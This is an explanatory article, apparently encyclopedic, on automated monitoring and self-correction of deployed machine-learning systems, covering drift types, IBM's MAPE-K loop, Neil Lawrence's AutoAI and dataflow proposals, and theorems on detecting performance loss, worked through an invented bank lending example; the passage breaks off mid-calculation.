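# Automated monitoring and self-adjustment of deployed AI systems

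## How a deployed system can watch and correct itself

Automated monitoring software keeps checking whether a deployed AI system still performs to a stated level. With self-adjustment, software also changes the system when performance has slipped, for instance by retraining a model or restoring an older one. Deployed systems need this because machine-learning models learn patterns from past data, and the world keeps changing after release. Most deployed systems also contain several models that use one another's outputs, so an error in one place often causes a bad decision elsewhere.

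A system can correctly detect that its performance has fallen and still make an automatic change that doesn't help. For example, a bank may correctly find that its loan decisions have got worse, retrain its model, and end up with a model that performs worse than the old one.

### The loan system

The bank is a convenient example. Neil Lawrence (2020), in *Deploying Machine Learning*, a talk on his work at the University of Cambridge, described a bank that forecasts a customer's income and spending and sets the terms of a loan accordingly. With a model for default added, the system has four parts:

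- an income forecast, which works from salary payments, rent received and the like;
- a spending forecast, which covers food, housing and entertainment;
- a default predictor, which takes both forecasts and gives the probability that the applicant will fail to repay;
- a lending rule, which grants the loan if the forecast income reaches a threshold and the predicted probability stays below a limit.

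Each of these is a *component*, a model or program in a larger system whose output other parts use as input. The bank also needs a *performance standard*, a stated and measurable requirement for the running system. For example, the bank might require that at most 5% of granted loans default within a year, or that refusal rates for creditworthy men and women differ by at most two percentage points. (The figures for this bank are invented.) A *deviation* occurs whenever the running system fails to meet its standard, whatever the cause.

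To check most standards, the bank needs *labels*, the true outcomes of its cases. Here the label is whether the borrower defaulted, which usually means missing three payments in a 12-month cycle, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). Labels come late, and in one set of loans described in the statistician David Hand's *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), nobody could tell a borrower's true class until the 24-month term ended. The bank never gets labels for applicants it refuses, which makes some deviations very hard to detect. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) treats even the default label as a proxy for credit risk, not a direct measure of creditworthiness.

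### Four things that can change

X is what the bank knows about an applicant, and Y is the outcome, either default or repayment. P(X) is how common each kind of applicant is, and P(Y | X) is the chance that an applicant with given characteristics will default.

*Input drift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. Suppose the bank starts advertising to recent graduates, and its applicants become younger and have shorter salary records. A graduate with a given record is as likely to repay as before, but the predictor was trained on few such people and may do badly on them. Hand says lenders update their rules every few months because of such changes in the customer population.

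The frequency of outcomes, P(Y), can also change while the people who default look, as a group, just as defaulters did before. Researchers call this *label shift*. Suppose a mild recession raises defaults from 4% to 6% of applicants. By Bayes' rule, everyone's odds of default are then multiplied by the same factor, (6/94) ÷ (4/96), or about 1.53, so an applicant whose risk was 10% now has a risk of about 14.5%. The predictor still ranks applicants in the right order, but all its probabilities are too low, so the lending rule approves too many applicants. Terminology varies. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, uses "label drift" for a shift in the model's own predictions, which a bank can see without waiting for repayments.

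In *concept drift*, the relation between inputs and correct answers, P(Y | X), changes. Label shift changes it too, but a single factor corrects for that. The 2023 review of stability tests gives an example from lending. A new lender enters the market and runs a credit check on the whole population for marketing. Every potential customer now has one more enquiry on file and looks riskier, though nobody's risk has changed, so three enquiries now indicate the same risk that two used to. The American mortgage crisis is a less clear-cut example. *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (2020) used records of 196,587 credit-card customers, fitted risk models to data from 2003 to 2005, and then searched the data from January 2007 to August 2008 for signs that the models no longer held.

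Unlike real drift, a *data fault* changes the recorded inputs but not what they describe. Suppose the payroll feed starts sending monthly salaries instead of yearly ones, though the applicants' incomes haven't changed. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) points out that adapting a model to such data is an error, even though a detector that uses only the error rate cannot distinguish the fault from real drift. If the bank retrains its income forecast on the monthly figures, the forecast will be about twelve times too high once someone fixes the feed.

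None of the four is a deviation in itself. The bank may stay well within its standard despite drift, and the 2020 credit-card paper includes a simulation in which the concept changes while the expected error rate stays the same. Once there is a deviation, the cause matters because a recession and a broken feed need different responses.

### The MAPE-K loop

The usual design for software that manages other software comes from IBM. In a keynote address in March 2001, its head of research, Paul Horn, proposed "autonomic computing", named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. IBM worried that systems with tens of millions of lines of code would soon be too complicated for the people who install and tune them. Kephart and Chess (2003) set out the design in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. An "autonomic manager" oversees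 an ordinary piece of hardware or software by repeating four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. The steps share a store of knowledge, so the loop is called MAPE-K.

The two halves are now called the *managed system* and the *managing system*. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the managed system as the part that deals with the users' concerns, and the managing system as the part that deals with how well the managed system does so. At the bank, the four components are the managed system. The managing system would go through the loop as follows.

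1. Monitor. Programs collect applications, forecasts, decisions and repayments, and compute statistics from them. A *monitor* is a program of this sort that raises an alarm when its statistic crosses a limit. One might track the share of new borrowers who miss a payment in their first three months, with a limit of 4%. Another might use the population stability index, which compares the make-up of today's applicants with a baseline: for each band of a variable, multiply the change in the band's share by the logarithm of the ratio of new share to old, and add up the results. If applicants under 30 go from 20% to 50% of the total, the index is about 0.42. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) took anything above 0.25 as meaningful drift.
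2. Analyse. Early missed payments have reached 5%. The managing system checks whether this is a real breach of the standard or a bad week, and looks for the cause. The input data pass their checks and the mix of applicants is stable, which points away from a faulty feed and towards the economy. If payments began to slip in March and the alarm came in June, the *detection delay* is three months.
3. Plan. The managing system compares the possible responses and picks one, say a retrained default predictor, together with an order of steps and a test that the new model has to pass.
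4. Execute. It puts the new predictor in place, perhaps for a fifth of applicants at first. Kephart and Chess already expected that no laboratory test could match the size of a real system, and suggested running new elements alongside trusted ones.

The knowledge store holds the standard, past versions of each component, a map of which component feeds which, and a record of earlier alarms and the results of the responses. After a change, the loop starts again, and monitoring now includes the effect of that change.

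People can take part at any point. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, distinguishes an operator in the loop, who carries out some of its functions, from an operator on the loop, who observes and steps in only when necessary. Naveed and colleagues use "fully automated monitoring" to mean finding problems and raising alerts without human help, so planning and execution may still be entirely manual.

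*Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart, 2005) describes a managing system that checks whether certain variables stay within agreed bounds and calls a planner if they do not. One of its examples is a database that must answer a given number of queries per minute. IBM's setting allowed faster feedback than the bank's, because a server can count queries immediately, while a bank has to wait a year or two to count defaults.

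### Corrective actions and what they cost

A *corrective action* is whatever follows the alarm. The main ones look like this at the bank:

| Action | At the bank | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | Fit the default predictor to recent loans | Computing and staff time, a wait for labels, and lasting damage if the recent data are faulty |
| Switch model | Bring in a predictor fitted to earlier recession years | Upkeep of several models, and the risk of choosing the wrong one |
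| Return to an earlier version | Restore last quarter's predictor | Little computing, but no help if the world has changed and the model has not |
| Hand over to a simpler rule | Lend only up to a fixed multiple of documented salary | Cruder decisions and more good applicants refused |
| Hand over to a person | Loan officers decide each case | Salaries and slow answers |
| Stop | Grant no loans for now | All new business, for as long as the stop lasts |

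The fix for a data fault is to repair the feed, and these actions only limit the harm in the meantime. In other fields, stopping is also more complicated than it sounds. Mahdavi Hezavehi cites a system for small drones that responds to trouble by stabilising the aircraft so that it can finish its flight, making it loiter, or landing it where it is.

Sadeghian and colleagues put the costs into a formula. They score a policy for responding to drift by

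U = (number of correct predictions) − C_r·N_r − C_a·N_a − C_b·N_b,

where N_r, N_a and N_b count the retrainings, the alerts to a person and the returns to an earlier version ("rollbacks"), and each C is the price of one such action in units of one wrong prediction. By default they set an alert at 5% of the price of a retraining and a rollback at 20%. So if a retraining costs as much as 100 wrong predictions, an alert costs 5 and a rollback 20, and the retraining pays only if it prevents more than 100 errors before the next change comes along. These ratios are assumptions and not measurements from a company's books. Their experiments also count every error alike, whereas a bank loses far more on a defaulted loan than on a good customer whom it turned away.

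People tend to forget that retraining takes time. In the same study's default settings, labels arrive 800 cases late, and a full retraining cycle takes about 6,390 cases from the start of the drift: 2,690 to gather enough labels and 3,700 to test the new model on live cases. If conditions change again before then, the new model arrives too late. Risk gets even less attention. Mahdavi Hezavehi finds that most methods for choosing an adaptation weigh only its expected benefit, several also weigh its cost, and hardly any account for what might go wrong.

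### Why components cannot be judged singly

Suppose the income forecast is 10% too high. The bank wants to lend to people who earn at least 30,000 a year, but its staff tuned the lending rule by looking at who repaid and settled on a threshold of 33,000. The two errors cancel, because someone who earns 30,000 is forecast to earn 33,000 and just passes.

Suppose a managing system monitors only the income forecast, and it finds and removes the 10% error. The forecast is now accurate, but the threshold is still 33,000, so the bank wrongly refuses everyone who earns between 30,000 and 33,000. An applicant who earns 31,500, and whose forecast used to be 34,650, no longer qualifies. Lowering the threshold to 30,000 without correcting the forecast would wrongly admit applicants with true incomes from about 27,300. The forecast and the threshold therefore have to change at the same time. Even then,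 the default predictor's risk estimates will be wrong, because the bank trained it on inflated incomes. An accurate forecast of 30,000 now gets the risk estimate that used to go with a true income of about 27,300.

Retraining everything downstream whenever a component changes would work here, but it does not always work. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, define a "self-defeating improvement" as one where a better component makes a later component worse even after the later one has been retrained. They produced such a case in a vision system for cars, where one model estimates depth from a pair of images and other models use those estimates to find cars and pedestrians. A new training objective cut the depth model's error from 1.28 to 1.21, but car detection, retrained on the new estimates, fell from 39.91 to 38.75 in average precision (a score out of 100). The likely reason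 is that the new depth model did better on near objects and worse on distant ones, and most cars are some distance away. Pedestrian detection fell further, from 34.42 to 27.64, but for a different reason. When the researchers trained that detector only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the new depth model improved its performance. The drop for cars is about one point on one dataset, so the study shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often.

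Giving every component its own managing system may make matters worse. Kephart warned that when several programs learn at once, each one's learning changes the conditions for the others, and the usual guarantees that learning will settle down no longer apply. Tracing a fault also becomes harder. In Kephart and Chess's illustration, an accounting system receives five new modules, and three of them soon give faulty output. The managing software restores the old version, then uses a map of dependencies to work out which of the three caused the fault.

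Lawrence attributes this to how companies organise their work. They split a large system into services and make a team responsible for each service's output, so nobody is responsible for the whole system. As a remedy, he proposes a research programme called AutoAI, which would monitor chains of components as well as individual ones. It is separate from IBM's product of the same name, which automates model building.

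### What different kinds of evidence can show

A design proposal such as AutoAI can show that the parts of a system fit together in principle, and a prototype can show that the system can be built, but neither shows whether a bank's loan decisions would improve. A mathematical proof is more general because it covers every system that meets its assumptions. It can even establish that no monitor of a certain type will ever detect a certain change. But the proof does not establish whether a particular bank meets those assumptions, so that has to be checked separately.

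In controlled experiments, researchers often introduce the drift themselves. Because they know when it began, they can measure the detection delay, and they can run the same data with and without the correction. These experiments therefore provide the best evidence on whether correction helps, but they are less realistic, because artificial drift tends to be cleaner than real drift and all the labels are available. Observations of deployed systems are more realistic but usually lack a comparison, because few operators keep an uncorrected copy running.

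Surveys record what practitioners say they do, which is good evidence of their habits but weak evidence of results. An incident report proves that a failure is possible but not how often it happens, because failures that a monitor prevented produce no report. The rules on automatic changes show which changes a regulator will accept without fresh approval, but those changes can still turn out to do harm.

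## The AutoAI proposal and what has been built of it

Lawrence presented AutoAI in *Deploying Machine Learning*, the 2020 talk that includes the loan example, and in a companion talk, *Auto AI and Machine Learning Systems Design*, which covers data streams in more detail. The programme's formal plan is the AutoAI Research Team's *Machine Learning from Innovation to Deployment* (2022). It starts from the observation that a significant proportion of attempted AI deployments fail, and links many of the failures to the systems' growing complexity.

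The remedy starts with engineers rebuilding the system so that a program can trace how data move between components. They then add statistical models that monitor the components and predict how a change in one will affect the others.

### Technical and intellectual debt

Lawrence worked on machine learning at Amazon, and he uses the company's history to explain how companies came to divide up their software. Amazon's first website ran on a single large program called Obidos. By the early 2000s it had become hard to maintain, and in 2006 the company finished replacing it with separate services that send one another requests over a network. Software engineers call this division "separation of concerns". Each service's team is responsible for its availability and speed as well as its output. Frederick Brooks observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project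 makes it later, because the others must spend time training them. Dividing the software also eases this problem.

The division causes two problems, which Lawrence calls *technical debt* and *intellectual debt*. Technical debt, a term Sculley and others applied to machine learning in 2015, is the inability to maintain a complex software system. A bank with this problem cannot safely change its loan system. Intellectual debt, Jonathan Zittrain's term, is the inability to explain such a system. It prevents a bank from telling applicants why it refused them loans, although Lawrence reads the EU's data protection law as requiring the bank to explain such decisions.

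Zittrain traces intellectual debt to individual models that nobody can interpret. Lawrence only partly agrees. He thinks statisticians already have good tools for a single model whose purpose is known. They can approximate the model by a straight line near a given case, change one input and see whether the decision changes, or test accuracy and fairness on a fresh set of cases. He expects interactions between components to cause the lasting trouble, especially once other teams have put a component to new uses and everyone has forgotten its original purpose.

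His slogan is therefore that the field must move from "FIT models" to "FIT systems", where FIT stands for fairness, interpretability and transparency. Components that each pass a fairness check can still make up an unfair system. Suppose that a group of applicants all earn 33,000 and the bank lends only to people whose forecast income is above 30,000. The forecast is right on average for both sexes, but it varies more for the women because their salary records have more gaps. Half the men get a forecast of 31,000 and half get 35,000, while half the women get 29,000 and half get 37,000. The forecast passes a check of average error by sex and the lending rule applies the same threshold to everyone, but the bank still refuses half the women and none of the men.

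Lawrence also argues more generally for testing after release. Engineers usually design a system to achieve one fixed objective efficiently. In an uncontrolled environment, the right objective changes and nobody can list in advance every way the system might fail, so tests written at design time will miss some failures.

### Data-oriented architecture

*Real-world Machine Learning Systems* (Cabrera, Paleyes and colleagues, 2023), a survey from Lawrence's group, points out that good data management requires a system to expose its data, but engineers design services to hide theirs behind interfaces. In a bank whose software is built this way, the lending program requests a forecast from the income service and may never store the result. Anyone who wants to monitor the forecasts has to ask the income team to build a way to access them.

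A *data-oriented architecture* exposes the flow of data between components so that a program can inspect it. In Lawrence's version, components read from and write to *streams*, which are growing sequences of records. When a new salary payment arrives, the income forecast recalculates and publishes its result, which triggers the default predictor. The streaming software stores the records, so any component or monitor with permission can read them later.

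Two rules make this useful for monitoring. Every component must declare its inputs and outputs, and components must be *stateless*, meaning they keep no hidden memory that affects their results. Suppose the default predictor stored a running average of recent incomes internally. Two identical applications could then get different risk estimates on different days, and nobody could reproduce either estimate from the records. The second rule requires the running average to be a stream too, along with the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training). The records therefore show a retrained default predictor as a dated change in one of its inputs.

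At Amazon, Lawrence's team began to build a programming language for such systems, called Milan, and released it as open-source software. It has three parts:

- a "stream algebra", which is a formal notation for how each stream depends on others;
- a library with which programmers write in that notation from Scala, an existing programming language;
- a compiler, which turns the result into a program for Flink, an existing system for processing streams.

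Lawrence says Milan looks much like Apache Beam, an older and more mature tool, except for the algebra. Engineers cannot connect two services in Milan without an entry in the algebra, so the algebra is always an up-to-date description of the system. A program can search the algebra and list every input that affects a loan decision. Lawrence notes that in a large company, perhaps none of the engineers who maintain the system could write that list.

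The search also has a legal use. Lawrence suggests that mathematical proofs could show that a decision does not depend on a protected characteristic such as sex. For the bank, such a proof might show that no chain of streams leads from the recorded field "sex" to the lending rule. It would not rule out a model inferring sex from other data, such as a first name or a pattern of part-time work.

IBM's autonomic computing also relied on a map of the components, but someone had to supply the map or the managing system had to infer it. Lawrence proposes changing the managed system itself so that the map comes with the code.

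### Models of the models

Lawrence calls the second part of the remedy "meta-modelling". Its simplest form is novelty detection, in which a program learns what a stream normally looks like and raises an alarm when new records differ. If the income forecast has always produced values between 8,000 and 250,000, a run of forecasts around 2,500 would trigger the alarm.

Novelty detection is one kind of *progression testing*, Lawrence's term for statistical tests that engineers keep running after deployment and add to as the system changes. These tests check whether the system does well at its present use, which may be new, while ordinary software tests are written at design time and check that a program still does what its programmers intended. If the bank starts using its income forecast to set credit-card limits, the old tests don't cover that decision. In Lawrence's plan, software would recompile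 the stream algebra around the new decision, find everything that feeds into it, and derive tests of accuracy and fairness for that chain. He says the best teams already monitor and retrain single models in this way, so the new element is creating tests for whole chains automatically.

The more ambitious meta-models are *emulators*, fast statistical models that approximate another model or simulation and estimate the uncertainty of their own predictions. Engineers run the original on a modest number of inputs, fit the emulator to the results, and then use it in place of the original. Where the emulator's uncertainty is too large, they go back to the original. They can also use an emulator to compare several simulations with real measurements and estimate where each one is reliable, or to help decide whether the next experiment should be a simulation or a real-world trial.

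In Lawrence's notation, a component or group of components defines p(y_i | y_j), the probability distribution of some variables y_i given others y_j. For the default predictor, y_j would be the two forecasts and y_i the risk of default. The emulator approximates this distribution with s(y_i | y_j). One emulator for all the variables would be too complex to build, so engineers make a separate one for each question. But the number of questions grows exponentially with the number of variables. The bank may want to predict a variable, already know it, or ignore it, so ten variables give 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, combinations. Lawrence therefore wants software that builds emulators on demand and reuses parts of old ones.

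Most emulators so far imitate a single component. To predict how a change in the income forecast affects loans, the bank would need a chain of them, and each link has to pass on its uncertainty. Lawrence calls this "deep emulation". A small calculation shows why the uncertainty matters. Suppose the first emulator predicts that an applicant's forecast income will be 36,000, with a standard deviation of 1,500. The second predicts a default risk of 8.8% at that income, with a standard deviation of its own of 0.5 percentage points, and its prediction falls by 0.4 points for every extra 1,000 of income. The uncertainty about income adds 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 points. If the two errors are independent, the total is

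√(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.78 points.

If the bank's limit is 10% and the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the true risk is above the limit is about 6%. If the chain dropped the first emulator's uncertainty, the calculated chance would be below 1%.

With a chain of this kind, the bank could also tune the whole system at once. *Bayesian optimisation* fits an emulator to the settings tried so far and their results, then uses the emulator's predictions and their uncertainty to choose which setting to try next. Lawrence considers automatic model building, usually called "AutoML", insufficient because it tunes one component at a time. His "Bayesian system optimisation" would jointly tune the forecast and the lending threshold, whose errors cancelled in the earlier example. At the design stage, it could also compare ways to divide up the task, such as using one model of what an applicant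 can afford instead of separate forecasts of income and spending.

### A deviation at the bank

The following example uses invented figures. The income team releases a new version of its forecast that counts overtime as regular salary. The new version predicts next month's pay more accurately, so it passes the team's own checks. But overtime is unreliable, and some new borrowers will struggle when it stops. In a service-oriented bank, the first clear sign would be a rise in defaults about a year later. In Lawrence's design, events could run as follows.

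1. A novelty detector on the forecast stream raises an alarm within a week, because average forecast income has gone from 34,000 to 36,000. The salary payments look the same as before. The model's parameters changed on Monday.
2. Software follows the declared streams and finds that the default predictor and the lending rule both use the forecast.
3. The software runs last month's applications again with the old parameters and leaves everything else alone. It can do so because the records are in storage and the components have no hidden memory. Approvals fall from 58% to 52%, so the new version accounts for the whole recent rise.
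4. A chain of emulators predicts that 5.6% of the new loans will default within a year, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The standard allows 5%, so the chance of a breach is about 98%.
5. The emulators estimate the effect of each response: restore the old forecast, raise the threshold, or retrain the default predictor. The bank tries the most promising one on a fraction of applicants.

The first three steps need only good records and modest statistics. Step 4 is much harder because the additional borrowers are people the bank used to refuse, so it has no repayment records for anyone like them. An emulator that accounted for this gap would give a larger standard deviation, say 1.5 points. The chance of a breach would then be about 66%, which is a weak basis for an automatic change.

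The design also helps less with concept drift. If a recession makes the same applicants riskier, the salary payments and forecasts may look normal for months. An emulator of the default predictor would not help, because it would imitate the predictor's outdated risk estimates. Lawrence proposes checking emulators against real data, but for loans the real data are the repayments, which the bank has to wait for.

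### What the group has built and tested

Milan and Emukit, a package of emulation tools that Lawrence's team developed at Amazon, are both public. Lawrence planned to combine them and work with a network called Data Science Africa to test the result on real problems. One of his examples is SafeBoda, a company in Kampala that matches passengers with motorcycle taxis. He wants a small team of engineers to be able to maintain a system as complex as SafeBoda's without help from a large foreign company.

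The Cambridge group's experiments have mostly concerned the architecture. In *Towards better data discovery and collection with flow-based programming*, Paleyes, Cabrera and Lawrence (2021) compared services with *flow-based programming*, in which a program is a network of components that pass data along their connections. They developed a data-processing application and measured what adding machine learning to it involved under each approach. They concluded that flow-based programming had "great potential" for this kind of work. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Flow Based Programming in the Machine Learning Deployment Context* (2022), the same researchers extended the comparison to four applications, using services as the baseline and including code quality among the criteria. They found that flow-based programming made data simpler to find and collect, but they also identified gaps that hinder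 its wider use.

That result is plausible, because in a flow-based program the data for a new model already pass along a visible connection, and a developer only has to collect them there. Easier access to the data should make monitors easier to add, but the comparison concerns programmers' work and does not establish that those monitors would catch a deviation. The applications were also prototypes, which the group describes on its project page, *Evaluation of dataflow for ML deployment*, as illustrations of typical situations in various industries. Prototypes have few of the old connections and forgotten uses that Lawrence blames for intellectual debt.

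The group's design has also gone into a product. Paleyes's doctoral thesis, *Towards Maintainable and Explainable AI Systems with Dataflow* (2023), presents Seldon Core v2, an open-source platform for running machine-learning models, and measures how much performance the platform loses by using dataflow, the general name for designs like the group's. Seldon, the company behind the platform, explains in its documentation why it changed the first version's design, in which a central program called an orchestrator passed requests from model to model. The orchestrator slowed the system down, could stop everything if it failed, and made it difficult to trace what had happened to the data on the way. This is the vendor's own account, but it shows that a company found the argument convincing enough to rebuild its software.

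The thesis also connects dataflow programs to causal inference, the study of cause and effect. Researchers in that field draw *causal graphs*, with arrows from causes to effects, but in medicine or economics they often have to guess where the arrows go. In a dataflow program, the connections between components already form such a graph. If the components have no hidden memory, a component's output can change only because its inputs changed or the component itself did. Paleyes uses this to find the component responsible for a fault, a method called *causal fault localisation*, and demonstrates it in several dataflow systems. *Dataflow graphs as complete causal graphs* (Paleyes, Guo, Schölkopf and Lawrence, 2023), a separate paper in AutoAI's publication list, covers the theory.

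To apply this principle to the bank, suppose approvals fall from 52% to 45% after two changes in the same week, a new spending forecast and an advertising campaign that brings in recent graduates. The bank reruns the new applications with the old forecast, and approvals come to 50%. This suggests that the forecast caused five points of the fall and the graduates two. If the bank instead runs the old applications through the new forecast and gets 48%, the split is four and three. The two answers differ because the changes interact, and a common solution is to average them, which gives 4.5 and 2.5. This example illustrates the general idea and is not the procedure from the thesis. The graph covers only the software, so the bank can use it to trace the fall to the spending forecast or to a change in the applicants, but not to the advertising campaign or a recession.

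Of the group's later papers, *Self-sustaining software systems (S4)* (2024), a workshop paper by Cabrera, Paleyes and Lawrence, comes closest to the self-adjustment in the original plan because it is about interpreting and adapting software. Other papers on the AutoAI list are about whether causal methods can speed up experiments on software, and how systems engineering should change now that large language models exist.

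### How many deployed systems already work this way

Cabrera and colleagues also looked for the architecture in systems that other people had built. Their search produced 34,932 papers. Automatic filters cut these to 5,559, manual selection and a search of later citations left 103, and two researchers read those in full and kept 45. Each of the 45 describes a machine-learning system in real use. None of the builders had set out to follow a data-oriented architecture, so the survey team judged from each description how far the system fitted one. These are the results for four of the features, with the survey's percentages converted to numbers of systems:

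| Feature | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components share one store or stream of data | 27 | 6 | 12 |
| Components communicate only through such data, without direct calls | 15 | 7 | 23 |
| Data storage is spread over several machines | 8 | 8 | 29 |
| Components work without waiting for one another | 11 | 22 | 12 |

The third feature reflects the survey's addition to Lawrence's original design, which is to store and process data near the people who produce them. The survey favours this partly for privacy and partly because many organisations cannot afford large cloud services, but most of the 45 systems rely on central storage.

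Only one of the 45 systems used its shared data to monitor itself. In that system, a robot platform for security and care work, a component reads the stored history of the robot's condition and surroundings to predict what will happen next. The other systems with shared data already had what Lawrence's first step is meant to provide, but their builders did not report using it for monitoring. Open data may be necessary for the kind of monitoring he wants, but it does not lead to that monitoring on its own.

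The sample has weaknesses, some of which the survey team points out. Companies often publish nothing about their systems, and the team left out papers that said too little about the architecture. One researcher did the manual filtering. The people who classified the systems also favour the architecture, and a label such as "partly" can be applied generously. A revised version of the survey, *Machine Learning Systems* (*ACM Computing Surveys*, 2025), also concludes that most of the systems adopt the architecture only in part.

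### What exists only on paper

Engineers can already build and use stream-based systems, emulators of single components and causal fault localisation. Cabrera and colleagues also propose a "shadow system", a network with one emulator for each component, but wrote in 2023 that it needed two advances to become more than a concept. Researchers must find a way to fit emulators to software components automatically and at scale, since existing work mostly deals with tuning a system's settings. They must also work out how to combine emulators so that uncertainty passes efficiently from one to the next. The second problem is harder because few ordinary programs can accept or return an uncertainty along with a number.

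The automatic creation of progression tests and the optimisation of a whole system are also still proposals, as is the complete loop, in which software detects a deviation in a chain of models, picks a corrective action and carries it out. The experiments on flow-based programming deal with access to data, and the work on fault localisation deals with the search for causes. Neither tests whether an automatic correction improves the decisions at the end of the chain. In 2020, Lawrence called the automatic deployment of emulators "highly ambitious".

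### Objections to the design

The obvious objection is the cost of rebuilding existing systems. Lawrence's companion talk recommends that organisations consider a "major re-architecting" of their systems, and a bank with hundreds of working services would have to spend years on that before it saw much benefit. Services also let teams work independently and release software quickly, and Cabrera and colleagues acknowledge that cloud-hosted services are easy to scale and rarely unavailable. Engineers have long experience of running services, but the survey found no comparable body of knowledge for data-oriented systems and no standard guide to choosing the tools.

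Lawrence has several replies. Model builders can keep their usual tools, because Milan restricts only hidden memory. An organisation can get some of the benefit from ordinary databases if it keeps careful records of where data came from and saves regular snapshots. The programme should also bring benefits in stages, with automatic monitoring of accuracy and fairness available well before the full network of emulators. The last reply is the most persuasive, because the first three steps in the overtime case need no emulators, and a bank could start with the streams that feed its loan decisions and leave the rest of its software unchanged. But the resulting map would leave out unconverted services, so a fault that starts in one of them would have no visible source.

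Openness also creates a security problem. If many components can read a stream of salary payments, an intruder or a careless employee can read it too. Cabrera and colleagues warn that malicious parties could copy or alter shared data. They suggest processing sensitive data close to the source or computing on encrypted data, but say that the encryption methods are often still too slow.

Accuracy is a harder problem, because an emulator is least reliable when the bank most needs it. Engineers fit it to the system's past behaviour, and a deviation often means that the system has entered new conditions. Lawrence's answer is for the emulator to report its uncertainty, which should grow in unfamiliar conditions, so that engineers know when to return to the original component. This works for predicting how the software will behave, because the bank can always run the software itself. To learn how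 borrowers will behave, the bank has to lend some money and wait. If the emulator understates its uncertainty in the meantime, the managing system may make a change in the wrong direction.

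## Mathematical results on detecting a fall in performance

A bank may have to wait a year or more to see whether its loans are repaid. Until then it has only the applications, the forecasts and its own decisions, and no amount of that data is enough to judge its lending without further assumptions.

### Same applications, different borrowers

Suppose that out of 10,000 applicants, 8,500 have a clean credit file and 1,500 have a missed payment on record. The bank lends to everyone with a clean file and refuses everyone else. Of its 8,500 borrowers 400 default, which is 4.7% and meets the standard of 5%. (The bank's figures are again invented.)

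Next year's applications look exactly the same. Perhaps nothing has changed, or perhaps a recession has doubled the default rate among people with clean files to 9.4%. A monitor that uses only applications, forecasts and decisions receives the same data in both cases, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm. If it has an 80% chance of detecting the recession, it also has an 80% chance of raising a false alarm if nothing has changed.

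A visible change in the applications doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the share of applicants with a missed payment rises from 15% to 20%. The bank may have advertised in a new area, so that it gets more such applicants but each kind of applicant repays as before (input drift). Or a recession may have doubled the number of people who would default, while defaulters as a group look as they always did (label shift). Both explanations fit the new applications perfectly:

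| Per 10,000 applicants | Last year | Input drift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, would have defaulted | 600 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 900 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Granted, default | 400 | 376 | 800 |
| Granted, repay | 8,100 | 7,624 | 7,200 |
| Default rate of granted loans | 4.7% | 4.7% | 10% |

Under input drift the bank still meets its standard, and under label shift it has twice the permitted default rate.

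### What the theorems rule out

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives the general result. Even someone who knows the complete old joint distribution of inputs and labels, and the complete new distribution of inputs, can work out a classifier's new accuracy only if the assumptions about the change leave exactly one possibility for the new P(Y | X).

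Suppose there are two possible outcomes, default and repayment, and two different versions of P(Y | X), A and B, both fit everything the bank knows. A classifier that predicts default for applicants who are likelier to default under A than under B, and repayment for everyone else, is more accurate if A is true than if B is true. The bank cannot tell which is true, so it cannot determine the classifier's accuracy. Garg and colleagues conclude that estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best possible predictor.

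The theorem covers methods that must work for any classifier, but a particular measure may be little affected by whether the change is input drift or label shift. In the table, the bank makes the right decision for 84.2% of applicants under input drift and 84.0% under label shift. An estimate of overall accuracy would therefore be nearly right in both cases, even though the default rates are very different.

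Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method. They use old labelled data to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate. The share of new cases below that threshold is then the estimated error rate on the new data. In their tests, the method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones, but they point out that it must fail for some kinds of change. For the bank, it would give the same estimate for both columns of the table.

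Earlier theorems concern the harder task of learning a good model for new conditions from old labelled data and new unlabelled data, so they are relevant to automatic correction as well as detection. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) examined three assumptions: the old and new inputs are similar, some single classifier does well on both, and P(Y | X) is unchanged. They proved that if either of the first two assumptions is missing, the other two don't guarantee success. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the learned classifier in such cases can, with a probability of more than one half, be wrong more than half the time.

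This is consistent with Garg and colleagues' result that an unchanged P(Y | X) is enough as long as the new inputs fall within the range of the old ones, because they assume complete knowledge of the distributions, while a learner has only samples. If the bank has lent to only five recent graduates, it knows very little about graduates' risk, even if that risk is constant. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that the number of cases needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. They also proved that unlabelled data can help, since in some settings most of those cases can be unlabelled.

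One of the 2010 results shows that self-adjustment can make a model much worse. A common correction is to retrain on old cases, giving more weight to those that resemble the new inputs. Ben David and colleagues constructed pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, but this reweighting greatly improves the model in one and badly damages it in the other.

### Assumptions that make detection possible

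If the bank assumes that only input drift occurs, it can estimate its new default rate at once. It weights each old case by the new frequency of that kind of applicant divided by the old frequency. Applicants with a missed payment get a weight of 20/15 ≈ 1.33, and the others get 80/85 ≈ 0.94. All granted loans have the same weight, so the estimate stays at 4.7%.

If the bank assumes label shift instead, it first has to find the new share of defaulters, π. Last year 60% of the people who defaulted or would have defaulted had a missed payment on file, against 10% of the others. (This treats the outcomes of last year's refused applicants as known, which they wouldn't be in practice.) The new share of 20% therefore requires

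0.6π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.2,

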